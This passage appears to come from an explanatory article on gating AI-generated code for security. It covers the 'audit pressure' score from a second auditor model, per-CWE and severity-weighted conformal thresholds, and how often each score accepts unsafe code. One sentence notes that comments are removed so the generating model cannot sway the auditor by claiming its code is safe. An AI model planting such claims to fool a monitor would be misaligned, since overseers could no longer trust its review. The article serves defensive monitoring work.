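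Many public archives contain only vulnerable functions, so a detector trained on them can also mistake a project's formatting and naming habits for signs of vulnerability. One version of Zhao and colleagues' detector flagged 94.0% of 1,924 harmless functions that came from files in these archives but weren't used in training. Their full training method reduced this to 41.5%. Such false alarms don't threaten the false acceptance limit, but the first version would reject almost all the safe code of a team whose projects looked like those files.

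### A second model that reads the code

Rahman and colleagues propose a score that they call audit pressure. A second model, the auditor, reads the finished program under two instructions, one to review it for security and one to review it for style. In both cases it should output the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The method doesn't generate any text. It only computes how likely the auditor would be to copy each token of the program, and then takes

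pressure = log(probability under the style review) − log(probability under the security review).

In one example, the program passes a user's expression to Python's `eval`, which can run arbitrary code. After the word `eval`, the program's next token had a probability of 51% under the style review but less than 1% under the security review, where code that parses the input safely was more likely. The pressure on that token is at least log(0.51/0.01), or 3.9. A missing check also produces pressure, on the line just after the place where the reviewer would have inserted it.

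The method first removes comments so that the generator can't influence the auditor's assessment by writing that the code is safe. It then adds up the positive values within each statement and uses the highest statement total as the program's risk score. A sum over the whole program would penalise longer programs, which are often more secure because they contain more checks.

On 3,506 working programs, Rahman and colleagues compared several scores at a threshold that would let a gate accept 88% of safe code:

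| Risk score | Unsafe programs accepted |
|---|---|
| Random | 88% |
| Static analysers | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 79% |
| Auditor asked whether the code is vulnerable, yes or no | 73% |
| Audit pressure | 68% |
| Audit pressure combined with static analysers | 63% |

Audit pressure is the best single score, but all of these acceptance rates are far above 5%. About 82% of unsafe programs get no relevant warning from the static analysers. To lower the rate to 5%, a gate that uses only the presence or absence of such a warning could accept only about 6% of the programs without one, chosen at random. It would then accept 5.4% of safe code, barely more than the 5% a random score would accept. Extrapolating with normal distributions, a gate with the same 5% limit would accept about 17% of safe code using audit pressure and 21% using the combination. These are rough estimates, but they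 suggest that a strict gate using any of these scores would reject most safe code.

Audit pressure does better at its intended task, choosing among programs written for the same prompt. When a set of up to six samples contained both secure and insecure working programs, picking the one with the lowest pressure gave secure code 74% of the time, compared with 54% when picking at random and 65% when picking by the generator's own uncertainty. Using the auditor's yes-or-no answer did equally well with half the computation. But only 1,305 of the 9,889 combinations of model and task, about 13%, included both kinds of program.

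Scores don't transfer well between tasks. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the generator explained 6%. Some security tests also enforce requirements that aren't in the prompt and that no reviewer could infer from the code. A team could use audit pressure to choose one candidate per prompt and calibrate a gate on the chosen candidates, but the gate would still have to compare scores across prompts.

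A rejection is also less of a problem if a person then reviews the program, because reviewers can use audit pressure to decide where to look. Among insecure programs where an analyser could confirm the flaw's location, the vulnerable statement ranked first by audit pressure in 58% of cases and in the top three in 85%.

### One limit and many types of weakness

Suppose 90% of unsafe programs have a type of weakness that the gate accepts 1% of the time, and the other 10% have a type that it accepts 41% of the time. The overall false acceptance rate is

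0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%.

The gate meets its limit, but 82% of the unsafe programs it accepts have the rarer weakness.

Large differences of this kind are plausible, because the same score can rank programs well for one type of weakness and backwards for another. Across tasks involving CWE-347, the failure to verify a cryptographic signature properly, audit pressure had an AUROC of 0.18, meaning that a secure program usually scored as more suspicious than an insecure one. For cross-site request forgery, where another website triggers actions in a user's name, the AUROC was 0.33.

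*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) recommends Mondrian conformal prediction when performance is worse for some groups than for others. The method calibrates a separate threshold for each group. For code, the team would apply the rank rule separately to the unsafe calibration programs of each CWE type. But the gate can't select the right threshold for a new program, because the program's weakness, if any, is unknown.

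One solution is to group programs by a visible feature, such as whether they query a database or handle passwords, and give each group its own threshold. The other is to calculate a threshold for every CWE type and use the lowest for all programs. Lowering a threshold can only reduce acceptance, so the average limit then holds for each type. With the high-confidence rule, the limit holds for all types at once with the chosen confidence. The team doesn't need to correct for the number of types, because if the lowest threshold is too high for any type, it is also too high for the type that needs the strictest threshold.

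Either approach needs at least 19 unsafe programs in every group for a 5% limit, or 59 for 95% confidence in that limit. The 31 CWE types in CWEval would therefore require 589 or 1,829 unsafe programs. Rahman and colleagues used 899 tasks, but their breakdown by weakness covers only 17 types, each with at least 25 tasks.

Using the lowest threshold can also make the gate very strict. With 19 programs for each of 31 types, the gate would accept only programs that look less suspicious than all 589. If every type had the same distribution of scores, the average false acceptance rate would be 1/590, or 0.17%. With an AUROC of 0.8 and normally distributed scores, the share of safe code accepted would fall from 32% to about 4%. More examples per type would help, as would merging the types into a few broad groups such as injection, memory safety and access control, though a high false acceptance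 rate for one type could then go unnoticed within its group.

A pre-specified test in surgery found the same subgroup problem. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, calibrated a system that confirms from video whether a surgeon has exposed the anatomy properly before removing a gallbladder. With a 10% limit on wrong confirmations, the system wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 inadequate cases (10.5%), including 8 of the 39 on which experts had disagreed (20.5%). A rule that also protected the disputed cases wrongly confirmed only 2 of those 39, but it reduced timely confirmation of adequate cases from 35% to 10%.

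### Weighting by severity

Separate limits for each CWE type still count every vulnerability of that type as equally bad. A flaw that lets anyone run code on a server matters more than one that reveals a software version, and either may occur in several CWE types. *Broken by Default* (2026) examined 500 programs from each of seven models and recorded an average of 157 critical and 90 high-severity findings per model.

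Conformal risk control can take severity into account because its loss doesn't have to be 0 or 1. The team could give an accepted critical vulnerability a loss of 1 and an accepted minor one a loss of 0.1. Raising the threshold still can't reduce the loss on any program, so the guarantee applies. With 399 unsafe calibration programs and an alpha of 5%, the rule becomes

(total weight of accepted unsafe programs + 1) / 400 ≤ 5%.

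The total weight can be at most 19, which allows 19 critical vulnerabilities, 190 minor ones, or a mixture such as 10 critical and 90 minor. The team has to choose the weights before calibrating, and they should reflect how much worse it considers one vulnerability than another.

A weighted loss limits average harm but not the acceptance rate for critical vulnerabilities. If only 40 of the 399 unsafe programs were critical, the rule could let the gate accept 19 of them. In the surgical study, counting errors on disputed cases 5 or 11 times as heavily still left the error rate on those cases at 16% to 19%, above the 10% limit.

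To accept at most 1% of critical vulnerabilities, a team therefore has to calibrate a separate threshold on at least 99 critical examples, or at least 299 for 95% confidence. It can then use the lower of that threshold and the one from the weighted loss.
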